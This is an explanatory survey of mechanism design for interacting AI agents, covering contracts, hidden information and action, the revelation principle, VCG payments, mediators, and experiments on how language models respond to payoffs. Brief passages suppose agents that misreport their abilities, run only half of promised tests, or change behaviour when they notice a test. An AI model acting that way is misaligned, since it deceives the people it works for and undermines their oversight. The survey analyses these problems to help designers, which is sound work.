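# Mechanism design for interacting AI agents: what is established, and what happens when cheating is hard to see or contracts cannot say enough

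## What mechanism design is and what it assumes

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose rules and payments so that participants who pursue their own goals still produce the outcome the designer wants. Game theory usually takes the rules as fixed and predicts what the players will do, whereas mechanism design starts with the desired behaviour and looks for rules that would produce it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 Hurwicz described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 he added the question of whether participants have any reason to send truthful messages. He shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

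For most of its history, mechanism design dealt with people and firms, in areas such as auctions, taxes and the funding of bridges. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey of sixty years of work, notes that since 2023 learning AI systems have become both participants in mechanisms and designers of them. An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its deployer is the person or firm that runs it. When a buying agent negotiates with a selling agent, or the agents of rival firms use the same data service, what suits one deployer may not suit the other. A mechanism for such agents is a set of rules and payments added to their interaction to change the payoff of each action.

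### A game between two agents

A game specifies the agents, the actions each can take, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. For example, suppose agents A and B work for different deployers and query the same database. Each can query at a moderate rate (cooperate) or flood the database (defect). Flooding speeds up the agent's own work and slows the other's. The database is only an illustration, but the payoffs come from the prisoner's dilemma that *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses to introduce contracts between learning agents. They are negative because they measure losses, so −1 is better than −2. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

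| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting gets A 0 instead of −1 if B cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if B defects. A gains 1 by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the others do. Dominant strategies can also help the designer. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent that values an hour of computing time at 10 does best to bid 10, because its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays.

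An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the database game. Other games have several. If two agents must exchange files and can use either of two formats, as long as both use the same one, then agreeing on either format is an equilibrium, and neither choice is dominant.

Welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, is −2 when both cooperate, −3 when one defects and −4 when both defect. The game is a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting, but both do better when both cooperate than when both defect.

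### A contract that makes cooperation pay

Suppose that before they play, the two agents accept a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel and each still ends with −2. The other cells change as follows.

| With a transfer of 1.5 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

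Now A loses 0.5 by defecting, whatever B does, so cooperation is dominant. The same holds for any transfer *t* above 1. The payment an agent receives under the contract depends only on the other agent's action, so defecting always gains it 1 and costs it *t*, for a net gain of 1 − *t*. At *t* = 1, the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. When the contract works, nobody defects, so no money changes hands. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the same work, proves a much more general theorem of this kind.

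The transfers are budget-balanced, meaning that whatever one agent pays, the other receives. They shift payoffs between the agents without changing the welfare of any cell.

Voluntary participation requires that no agent do worse by joining a mechanism than by staying out. If either agent refuses the contract, both play the original game and each gets −2. With the contract each gets −1, so both accept. An agent that could get −0.5 by using a private copy of the database would refuse.

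In games that unfold in steps, an equilibrium can rest on a bluff. Suppose both agents have accepted the contract and B announces that it will defect anyway unless A first pays it a fee of 0.4. If A believes B, paying is A's best choice, since A ends with −1.4 if it pays and at best −1.5 if it refuses. Neither agent gains by departing alone from this arrangement, so it is an equilibrium. Yet if A did refuse, B would lose 0.5 by carrying out the threat. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out this bluff by requiring that the strategies remain an equilibrium at every point of the interaction, including points the agents never reach.

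### Hidden information and hidden action

Under the database contract, no agent has to report anything, and each agent's behaviour is easy to observe. Few real dealings are like this. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), separates two difficulties. The first is hidden information, or adverse selection, where an agent knows something that others cannot easily observe and may misreport it. The second is hidden action, or moral hazard, where an agent may not do what it agreed to do because others cannot easily watch it. For example, a coding agent could exploit hidden information by overstating its skill to win a job, or hidden action by running only half the tests after promising to run them all.

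Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, find both difficulties in systems where a supervisor agent hands subtasks to other language-model agents. Each sub-agent works from its own context window, the text it can see. The supervisor sees little of the sub-agent's reasoning, and checking intermediate work takes substantial resources. An agent can also combine the two kinds of cheating by misreporting what it is and then disobeying the instruction it gets in return, as Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) stress in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*.

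Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a miner whose employer can see whether gold turns up but not how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a find from one third to two thirds. Under a flat wage, the miner gains nothing from working hard. A bonus for a find makes hard work worthwhile if a third of the bonus exceeds the miner's cost of effort. With a bonus of 100, the employer's expected profit rises from 1,000 to about 1,433. The bonus works even though the employer never sees the effort, because it depends on a visible result that effort makes more likely.

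Hidden information calls for a different remedy, and Myerson's example of it is a sale. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 100 or 20 to the buyer, each with probability one half, and each trader knows only its own value. A sale is worth making unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. Suppose a trusted intermediary asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer reports the higher one, sets the price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer is honest, a seller whose value is 0 expects a profit of 30 from reporting it truthfully, since the price is equally likely to be 10 or 50. If the seller claims 80 instead, it sells only to the buyer with the high value, but at 90, so its expected profit rises to 45 and it has a reason to lie. The arithmetic is the same if the traders are AI agents.

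An agent's type is what it privately knows about itself, including its goals and abilities. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting its type honestly and doing what the mechanism calls for, given that the others do so too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two AI agents sharing a cake, each wanting as much as possible. If the agent that cuts must choose second, it does best to cut evenly.

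Myerson makes the sale incentive compatible by changing the prices and leaving some trades to chance. Two eager traders, a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 100, always trade at 50. When only one of them is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager one a profit of 20. Any higher profit would leave the reluctant trader with a loss. The seller with value 0 now expects 33.33 whether it tells the truth or lies, so honesty is an equilibrium. However, one time in twelve, the traders fail to make a worthwhile sale.

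Other mechanisms encourage honesty but fail to balance the budget. Suppose three agents are deciding whether to buy a shared dataset that costs 100 and is worth 50, 40 and 30 to them. Under a scheme that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised in the early 1970s, the group buys if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each agent pays the cost minus the total the others reported. No agent's report affects the size of its own payment, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But the payments are 30, 20 and 10, which together fall 40 short of the cost. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this failure to balance the budget the scheme's main drawback.

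In 1983 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can be efficient, budget-balanced and voluntary at once when a single buyer and a single seller each have a private value drawn from a continuous range and it is uncertain whether a sale is worth making. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, concludes that a designer has to decide which of these properties to relax and how much loss to accept in doing so.

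### The revelation principle

A proof like Myerson and Satterthwaite's has to cover every conceivable mechanism, including those with many rounds of offers and counter-offers, and the revelation principle makes that possible. Under this principle, a designer can reach any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism with a direct mechanism, where each agent just reports its type and honest reporting is an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard stated the first version in 1973, and several economists independently extended it over the following years.

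To see why, suppose that a selling agent does best in some bargaining protocol by exaggerating its costs by a tenth. A designer can build a new mechanism that asks the agent for its costs, adds a tenth to the reported figure and then runs the old protocol. The agent can't gain by misreporting to the new mechanism, because that would be equivalent to exaggerating by a different amount in the old one, where adding a tenth was already its best choice in equilibrium. Myerson's version also covers hidden action. The intermediary works out what each agent would have done under the old rules and recommends it, so no agent has a reason to disobey.

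Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore had to rule out only honest direct mechanisms. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives the size of the shortfall in one case. If the seller's and buyer's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible mechanism produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, so trades with smaller gains don't happen.

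The principle helps establish what is achievable, but much of the engineering remains to be done. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the honest mechanism need not be simple, fast or even computable. The principle can also identify recommendations that agents would have reason to follow, but *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) states that whether anyone can observe the action an agent finally takes is a separate matter.

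The revelation principle also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others. In an example from *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026), two agents report to a direct mechanism, and each loses 1 if one of them lies while the other tells the truth. Honesty by both is an equilibrium, but so is lying by both, which is worse for the designer. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. Payments nearly remove the problem when the agents' types are independent, each agent's valuation depends only on its own type, and money simply adds to or subtracts from payoffs. A designer who can set transfers without limit can then come as close as desired to the original result with a direct mechanism in which honesty is the only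 equilibrium.

### What the small contract takes for granted

The contract with a payment of 1.5 for defecting needs none of this machinery, because the example leaves out the hard parts. It assumes, for example, that someone always sees a defection. If an agent had an even chance of escaping notice, its expected payment would be 0.75, less than the 1 it gains by defecting, so it would still gain on average.

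The contract assumes that whoever sees the defection also knows which agent is responsible. Suppose the database's log records an overload but not its source. If each agent then owes the other 1.5, the payments cancel and the agents face the original dilemma again. If the innocent agent has to pay, the result is worse than having no contract, because a lone defector gets 1.5 instead of 0.

In the game, the contract can also describe what it forbids. There are only two actions, so "defect" needs no definition, but a working agent has many more. If the contract defines defection by the number of queries per minute, an agent can send fewer but heavier queries, put the same load on the database and owe nothing. Economists call something contractible when the parties can observe and verify it well enough for payments to depend on it. A query count is usually contractible, but "unreasonable load"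 may not be.

The last assumption is that an agent always pays what it owes. In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, an agent cannot break a contract it has accepted, because the transfer changes its reward automatically. Outside such a model, an agent with 0.8 in its account can lose at most 0.8 by defecting, which is again too little to deter it, and its deployer might shut it down before the payment is due.

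Even when all four conditions hold, the calculation assumes that the payoffs in the table determine what the agents do. Bergemann and colleagues allow that an AI system's "preferences" may be only shorthand for coherent behaviour. If so, a transfer of 1.5 influences an agent only as far as payments actually change its choices, and that has to be measured.

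## Checking that the agents respond to payments

Economists can usually assume that payments change how people and firms behave, because money buys things they want. Whether a payment changes an AI agent's behaviour depends on what the payment is.

### What a payment to an AI agent is

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A transfer changes that reward. If the database contract applies during training, a lone defector's reward falls by 1.5 and the other agent's rises by 1.5, so training pushes both towards cooperation. To the extent that training succeeds, it makes agents maximise their payoffs, as the theory assumes. Bergemann and colleagues add that such rewards are free and unbounded, so an agent cannot run out of money to lose. But if an agent learned to flood the database before the contract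 existed and is no longer being trained, a new transfer won't change its behaviour until someone retrains it.

In experiments with language models, a payment is usually a line of text. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) lists "Points to YOU" for choosing blue or yellow: 3 if both players choose blue, 4 for choosing yellow when the other player chooses blue, and 0 for choosing blue when the other player chooses yellow. It ends by telling the model to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points". The model gets nothing it could keep or spend, so the points affect its choice only if it works out which action earns more and follows the instruction. The theory applies to the model only to the extent that it does both.

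In deployment, payments are usually money that the deployer pays or receives, so a fine of 1.50 dollars takes nothing from the agent that flooded the database. The deployer has to pass the incentive on by rewriting the agent's instructions, retraining it or replacing it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates replacement. It starts with six language models in equal shares and lets users move towards the models that earn more. Payments can change the mix of models in such a population even if no single agent reacts to a fine.

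A deployer could also ask the agent to weigh costs on the deployer's behalf, but the agent then needs a consistent idea of what the deployer would pay for. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for such judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. The models' answers had large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function, or scale of value, could reproduce.

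### How models choose in 1,535 scenarios

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 language models from 2024 and 2025 choose in games presented as realistic stories. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue with 1,612 usable entries. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged that 604 of these involved real strategic interaction and matched each to simple two-player games, about three on average. It then wrote a scenario for each of the 1,816 pairs of entry and game, and graded each scenario from 0 to 10 for realism and for correct game structure. The researchers kept the 1,535 scenarios that scored at least 8 on both.

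The largest group, with 490 scenarios, consists of prisoner's dilemmas. In one of them, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Speeding up alone is best for the minister and limiting alone is worst, but both sides do better if both limit. The other scenarios cover five games:

- Chicken (379 scenarios): each player wants to press on while the other yields, but both pressing on is the worst outcome.
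- Stag hunt (317): joint cooperation pays best, but cooperating alone pays worst, so there is a safe alternative.
- Coordination (180): the players only need to pick the same option, as with the two file formats.
- Battle of the sexes (141): the players want to match but prefer different options.
- No conflict (28): one action is best for everybody, which makes the game a sanity check.

A program confirmed that the payoffs in 1,530 of the scenarios had the right ordering for their game. Two of the researchers sorted 30 scenarios into the six games from the text alone and gave the same answer for 26. Another language model searched 2,666 reasoning traces for signs that the tested model had noticed the test and changed its behaviour, and flagged nine. These checks are reassuring about the structure of the games, but less so about the realism of the scenarios. GPT-5.1 graded the realism of its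 own writing and was also one of the 15 models tested.

Each model recommended an action to each player separately, seeing only that player's side of the story. A scenario counted as a success if the two actions together produced the highest possible welfare. The models succeeded in 61% of cases on average. The rate was 47% in both the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes, 57% in the stag hunt, 77% in chicken and 80% in coordination. Most of these choices are not random. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios, an average of 92% of runs matched the most common outcome for their scenario.

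A payoff maximiser always defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recommended cooperation to both players in 98% of them. It seems to need no contract there, but its high score is no evidence that it would respond to one. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast is much closer to the payoff maximiser that the theory assumes, with mutual cooperation in 2% of cases and mutual defection in 91%. Cooperation like Claude's is also easy to exploit. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell by about 44 percentage points.

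### Framing, order and instructions

The basic scenarios describe consequences in words, without numbers. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points and welfare-maximising play fell by 10.6, averaged over 14 models. They then removed the stories and left only the payoffs, with actions labelled A and B. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, 91% of the time. The table shows how often both players cooperated in each version, for eight of the models.

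| Model | Story without numbers | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% |

This explains much of why other experiments find so little cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, instruct each model to maximise its own points, and recent models then defect almost every time unless a mechanism is in place. The instruction sets a selfish goal, and an abstract game contains nothing else for the model to weigh. The defence minister's story, by contrast, mentions drones that kill without human confirmation and the risk of accidental escalation. A model that recommends limits may be counting harm to people left out of the payoff table, so it could be maximising something other than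 the payoffs the designer wrote down.

The models' reasoning fits this account. In reasoning traces from four models, appeals to a player's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the outcome fell short of the best possible, and appeals to total welfare were 21 points more common when the outcome was the best possible.

Smaller changes in wording matter too. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), moralised instructions raised cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although the payoffs and the model's assigned character stayed the same. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports a purer test of wording, in which each model was told how similar the other player was to it. The models cooperated less when they were given a difference score of (100 − X)% instead of a similarity score of X%, although the two scores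 convey the same fact.

The order of the options affected choices in the coordination scenarios. With payoffs shown, two copies of a model picked the same option about 85% of the time, but shuffling the options lowered this rate by 10.5 percentage points on average. The rate fell by 21 points for Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and by between 3 and 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Picking the first option is a sensible way to coordinate only if both players see the options in the same order, and deployed agents from different firms often won't.

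### Mechanisms written into prompts

Cobben and colleagues also tested five interventions on six models, each in four styles of wording. Every intervention consisted of a sentence or two added to the scenario, naming the action that would lead to a good joint outcome:

- Message: the other party has said that it will take its cooperative action.
- Contract: the other party has bound itself to take that action.
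- Penalty: both parties have signed a contract that fines whoever deviates.
- Payment: the other party offers substantial compensation for cooperating.
- Mediator: a respected third party privately recommends the cooperative action.

All five interventions raised the share of welfare-maximising outcomes above the 62% baseline. The contract raised it by 3 percentage points, and the mediator raised it by 31, to 93%. The average gain across the interventions ranged from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

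The theory does not fully explain the mediator's success. In a coordination game, a recommendation helps even selfish players because it shows both which option to pick, but in a prisoner's dilemma it changes no payoff, so a payoff maximiser would ignore it. Prisoner's dilemmas make up about a third of the scenarios, so the average could not have reached 93% unless the models cooperated in most of those too. They most likely followed advice from a source the prompt described as trustworthy. The penalties and payments are also weak tests of incentives, because the added sentences name the desired action and describe the penalties and payments as "significant" or "substantial" without giving an amount.

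The contract results look more like a response to incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is still the best reply to a player who must cooperate, so a one-sided commitment should achieve little. In chicken, the best reply to a player who must yield is to press on. When each player heard that the other would yield, the share of scenarios in which both pressed on rose from 6% to 38%. With the non-binding message, it rose to 26%.

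In all these scenarios, the model advised a person or organisation. Cobben and colleagues leave open how models choose when they act for themselves or on a user's behalf.

### Stakes and rewards

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes only the units, so a payoff maximiser should play as before. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five commercial models. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties to minimise, set at ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original. Across 10,000 games, the gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates at different scales ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64 for Grok 4.20, which cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another.

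Han and colleagues also told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At the two smallest penalty scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, and Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. The experiment does not show why. The researchers note that theory predicts no change in behavior as the penalties are scaled up only if the agent cares about nothing else, and the game's criminal interrogation story stayed the same as the penalties grew. People also react to the size of the stakes, though usually modestly.

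Larger payments do not always change an agent's choices much. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares GPT-4o's play at 50 and at 5,000 dollars per point. In six versions of a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, no choice frequency shifted by more than 12 percentage points.

A different question is whether a promised reward makes a model work harder. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) promised five older models a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars for a correct answer, and also tried threats. Neither had a meaningful overall effect on hard science and engineering questions, although accuracy on individual questions rose or fell unpredictably, by up to 36 percentage points.

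A model may have no use for a tip, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered seven models things they appeared to want. The researchers first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, and fitted a ranking to its choices. The ranking predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition.

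A panel of language models that was not told what the sponsor had offered chose the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Larger gaps in the ranking made no difference. Work done after a simple exhortation to do well won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work and the panel could detect it. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse.

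This result casts more doubt on the miner's bonus than on the database contract. The contract requires an agent only to choose between two actions, whereas the bonus relies on a reward to bring out effort that nobody can see. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of that kind of response in the models they tested. However, they did not test the most advanced models or instruct any models to pursue the outcomes on offer.

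### Treating agents as if they had preferences

The case for using mechanism design anyway does not require that an AI system want anything. Bergemann and colleagues compare the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without understanding how bidders' brains produce their choices. If an agent's choices are coherent enough, the designer can work with a utility function that represents them. Bergemann and colleagues also expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent. Interpretationism, a philosophical view discussed in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), goes further. It holds that a system has certain beliefs if observers can suitably interpret it as having them, though some versions add background conditions. A designer can leave open whether the system has beliefs and use the utility function only to predict its choices.

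The argument against assuming that agents respond to payments as predicted is that the predictions fail even where they should be easiest to get right. Claude 4.5 Opus went from almost always cooperating to never cooperating in games with the same payoffs, and Grok 4.20 reacted strongly to a change of units. Training can also replace an agent's preferences altogether. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* uses fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to give agents the rational or moral preferences the researchers choose.

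Bergemann and colleagues offer a partial answer by arguing that an AI system's preferences usually have to be understood relative to its instructions. On this view, a model told to maximise points and the same model advising a minister are two agents with different preferences, and each may be coherent. The theory can then still apply when the prompt is fixed. But evidence gathered under one prompt may not carry over to another, and if every rewording creates a new agent, the theory predicts very little. Zhou and Ackerman's results also show that coherent choices are not enough by themselves. The utility function has to cover the payments the mechanism makes and the behaviour it is meant to change.

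### Tests to run first

A designer can check this before building anything elaborate, by changing one feature of the game at a time and comparing the agents' behaviour with predictions based on the payoffs. In the database game, an agent gains 1 − *t* by defecting when the transfer is *t*, which gives the following predictions.

| Change | What a payoff maximiser does |
|---|---|
| Raise the transfer from 0.5 to 1.5 | Switches from defecting to cooperating |
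| Multiply all payoffs and the transfer by 100 | Plays as before |
| Reword the rules or rename the actions | Plays as before |
| List the actions in the opposite order | Plays as before |
| Make the other agent pay a defector 1.5 | Defects, and gains 2.5 by it |

The first test matters most, and it needs several values of *t*, including some close to 1. An agent that already cooperates at *t* = 0 does not need the contract, and one that still defects at *t* = 3 is not responding to it. Real agents will fall between these extremes, so the designer should compare effect sizes. If moralised wording changes cooperation more than raising *t* from 0.5 to 1.5 does, the outcome depends more on whoever writes the prompts than on the contract.

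The last test checks whether an agent is responding to the payments or just being obedient. An agent that cooperates only because it has read about a contract will keep cooperating when the contract rewards defection. The prompt should also state the payments without recommending an action, since an agent might follow the recommendation regardless of the payments.

The designer should look at each model separately. When Han and colleagues pooled their five models, cooperation varied by only 15 percentage points across the scales, because movements in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The tests should also use the instructions and model version that the deployer will run. Two of the models in GT-HarmBench, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, were no longer available when the researchers tried to repeat their runs, and a deployer who loses a model this way has to test its replacement from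 the beginning.

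## Choosing between payment rules, contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

An agent that passes such tests will respond to a mechanism, but the right mechanism depends on the problem. If the designer doesn't know how much a resource is worth to each agent, payments can make honest reports worthwhile. If everyone knows the payoffs but agents gain by defecting, the designer can choose among contracts, mediators, repeated interaction and a reputation system. These tools differ mainly in what someone has to observe, what the participants must commit to in advance, and who enforces the result.

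### Payment rules for honest reports

Suppose a block of computing time is for sale and is worth 10, 7 and 4 to three agents. In a second-price auction with honest bids, the agent with value 10 wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 8 or 50 would change neither the winner nor the price, while bidding 6 would lose it the block and the gain of 3. The agent with value 7 could win only by bidding above 10, and it would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it. If the winner paid its own bid, the agent with value 10 would gain more by bidding just above 7 than by bidding 10, but it would have to guess the others' bids.

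The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule extends this idea to any decision that affects several agents. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the loss its presence causes the others. In the auction, the agent with value 7 would have won if the top bidder had stayed away, so the top bidder pays 7. The other two agents don't affect the outcome by taking part, so they pay nothing.

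The rule is more useful when there are several different things to allocate. In the lecture slides *CSC304 L8*, Shah works through a case with two games consoles and four agents, each of which gets at most one console. The values below are for the same case, with a morning and an evening block of computing time in place of the consoles.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
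| **Morning block** | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **Evening block** | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The best allocation gives agent 4 the morning and agent 3 the evening, for a total of 13. Without agent 4, agent 3 would get the morning, which is worth 2 more to it than the evening, and agent 1 would get the evening, which is worth 4 to it, so agent 4 pays 6 and gains 1. Without agent 3, agent 4 would still get the morning and agent 1 would get the evening, so agent 3 pays 4 and gains 2.

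The payment rule makes honesty a dominant strategy here. An agent's payoff equals its own value plus everyone else's, minus the total the others would have had without it. The agent can't affect the amount subtracted, so it does best when the total value is as high as possible, and the organiser maximises that total if the agent reports honestly. *VCG Mechanisms* (Levin, 2009) describes this payoff as the agent's marginal contribution to the total.

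The VCG rule works without anyone checking the reported values, but it needs an organiser who sticks to the rule. An organiser who has seen the bid of 10 could invent a rival bid of 9.90 to raise the price. The organiser must also collect the payments and keep them away from the bidders. If the three agents owned the computer jointly and shared the price equally, the agent with value 7 could bid 9 and raise its own share from 2.33 to 3. Where some reports can be checked, audits can strengthen the incentive to be honest. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds audits to VCG-style payments for language-model agents that compete for a few slots by reporting how relevant they are to a task.

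Agents must also know their own values and be able to state them. When a resource can be divided in any proportion, as in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026), each agent must report what every possible share is worth to it. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that can't do this by asking them which options they prefer and estimating their costs from the answers. Honesty is then only approximately the best strategy. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many questions.

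Selling items one at a time can also undo the guarantee. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) notes that the argument for honest bidding in a chain of second-price auctions assumes that agents consider only the immediate transaction. Suppose two identical blocks are auctioned one after the other to three agents, who value a block at 10, 7 and 4 and need only one each. If the agent with value 10 bids honestly in the first auction, it wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If it sits out, the agent with value 7 wins and leaves, and the agent with value 10 can buy the second block for 4, gaining 6. Selling both blocks together under the VCG rule removes the reason to wait, because each winner pays 4. The rule still depends on agents bidding separately and under one identity each.

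A language model may not recognise that honesty is its best strategy. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models in second-price auctions with three bidders and values of up to 49 dollars. On average, the models bid between 0.50 and 5.30 dollars too little. Most often, they planned to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. The average shortfall was smaller, between 0.10 and 1.20 dollars, in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises and each bidder decides only whether to stay in. The best strategy and the outcome are the same as in the second-price auction. Telling the models that a bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, also helped, but asking them to think about their opponents made their bids worse. More capable models already bid close to their true values.

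Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found a sharper split between two models in a VCG-style auction. One bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only 3% of them, although its bids were close to its value. In every trial, the item still went to the agent that valued it most, presumably because small errors rarely change the order of the bids. Albayaydh and Zhao also note that Agent2Agent, a common protocol for communication between agents, specifies how messages travel but does not guarantee honesty or efficiency.

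### Contracts and promised payments

Besides making cooperation worthwhile, as the transfer of 1.5 did in the database game, a contract can produce trades that no other tool can. Suppose agent A could do a job that is worth 10 to agent B but earns A nothing, while A can earn 1 elsewhere. Without a payment, A is worse off doing the job, whatever B does. If B binds itself to pay 5 for the job, A ends up with 5 instead of 1, and B with 5 instead of 0. Tewolde and colleagues use this example to show how contracts differ from mediation, repetition and reputation.

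An outside party can sometimes steer agents by promising a payment it never has to make. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two deployers who must choose between free-form and structured messages for their negotiating agents. If both choose free-form, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose structured, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If their choices differ, each loses 2. If a platform promises to pay 8 to a deployer that chooses free-form when the other doesn't, free-form becomes each deployer's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform pays nothing.

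A trusted recommendation would also solve this problem. If a coin toss decided which format to recommend, each deployer would get 4 on average. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, payoff maximisers would ignore a recommendation to cooperate.

Contracts need a lot of observation and enforcement, because someone has to see what each agent did and be able to make it pay what it owes. A platform's promise to pay also works only if the deployers believe it has the money. Madmon and Tennenholtz expect such payments to suit platforms that already meter and bill usage. In open-source or decentralised systems, often nobody can collect them.

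### Mediators

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that agents can ask to play for them and that follows rules specified in advance. It can't force agents to use it. The mediator in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios had less power because it only recommended an action.

In the database game, suppose agents can hand their queries to a gateway. If both delegate, the gateway runs both sets of queries at the moderate rate, so both agents cooperate. If only one delegates, the gateway floods the database on that agent's behalf. The option to delegate adds a third row and column to the game's payoff table.

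| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **A delegates** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B acts for itself, A does as well by delegating as by defecting. If B delegates, A gets −1 by delegating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating without the gateway is worse than delegating whatever B does. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, and when both agents delegate, each gets −1 without any payment. The plan needs the threat to defect, because if the gateway always ran queries at the moderate rate, a lone delegator would get −3 against a defector, and defecting would be dominant again.

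*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses the same plan to introduce mediators for learning agents. It cites a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that in every symmetric game, where all agents have the same actions and payoffs, some plan makes delegating an equilibrium and achieves the highest possible welfare.

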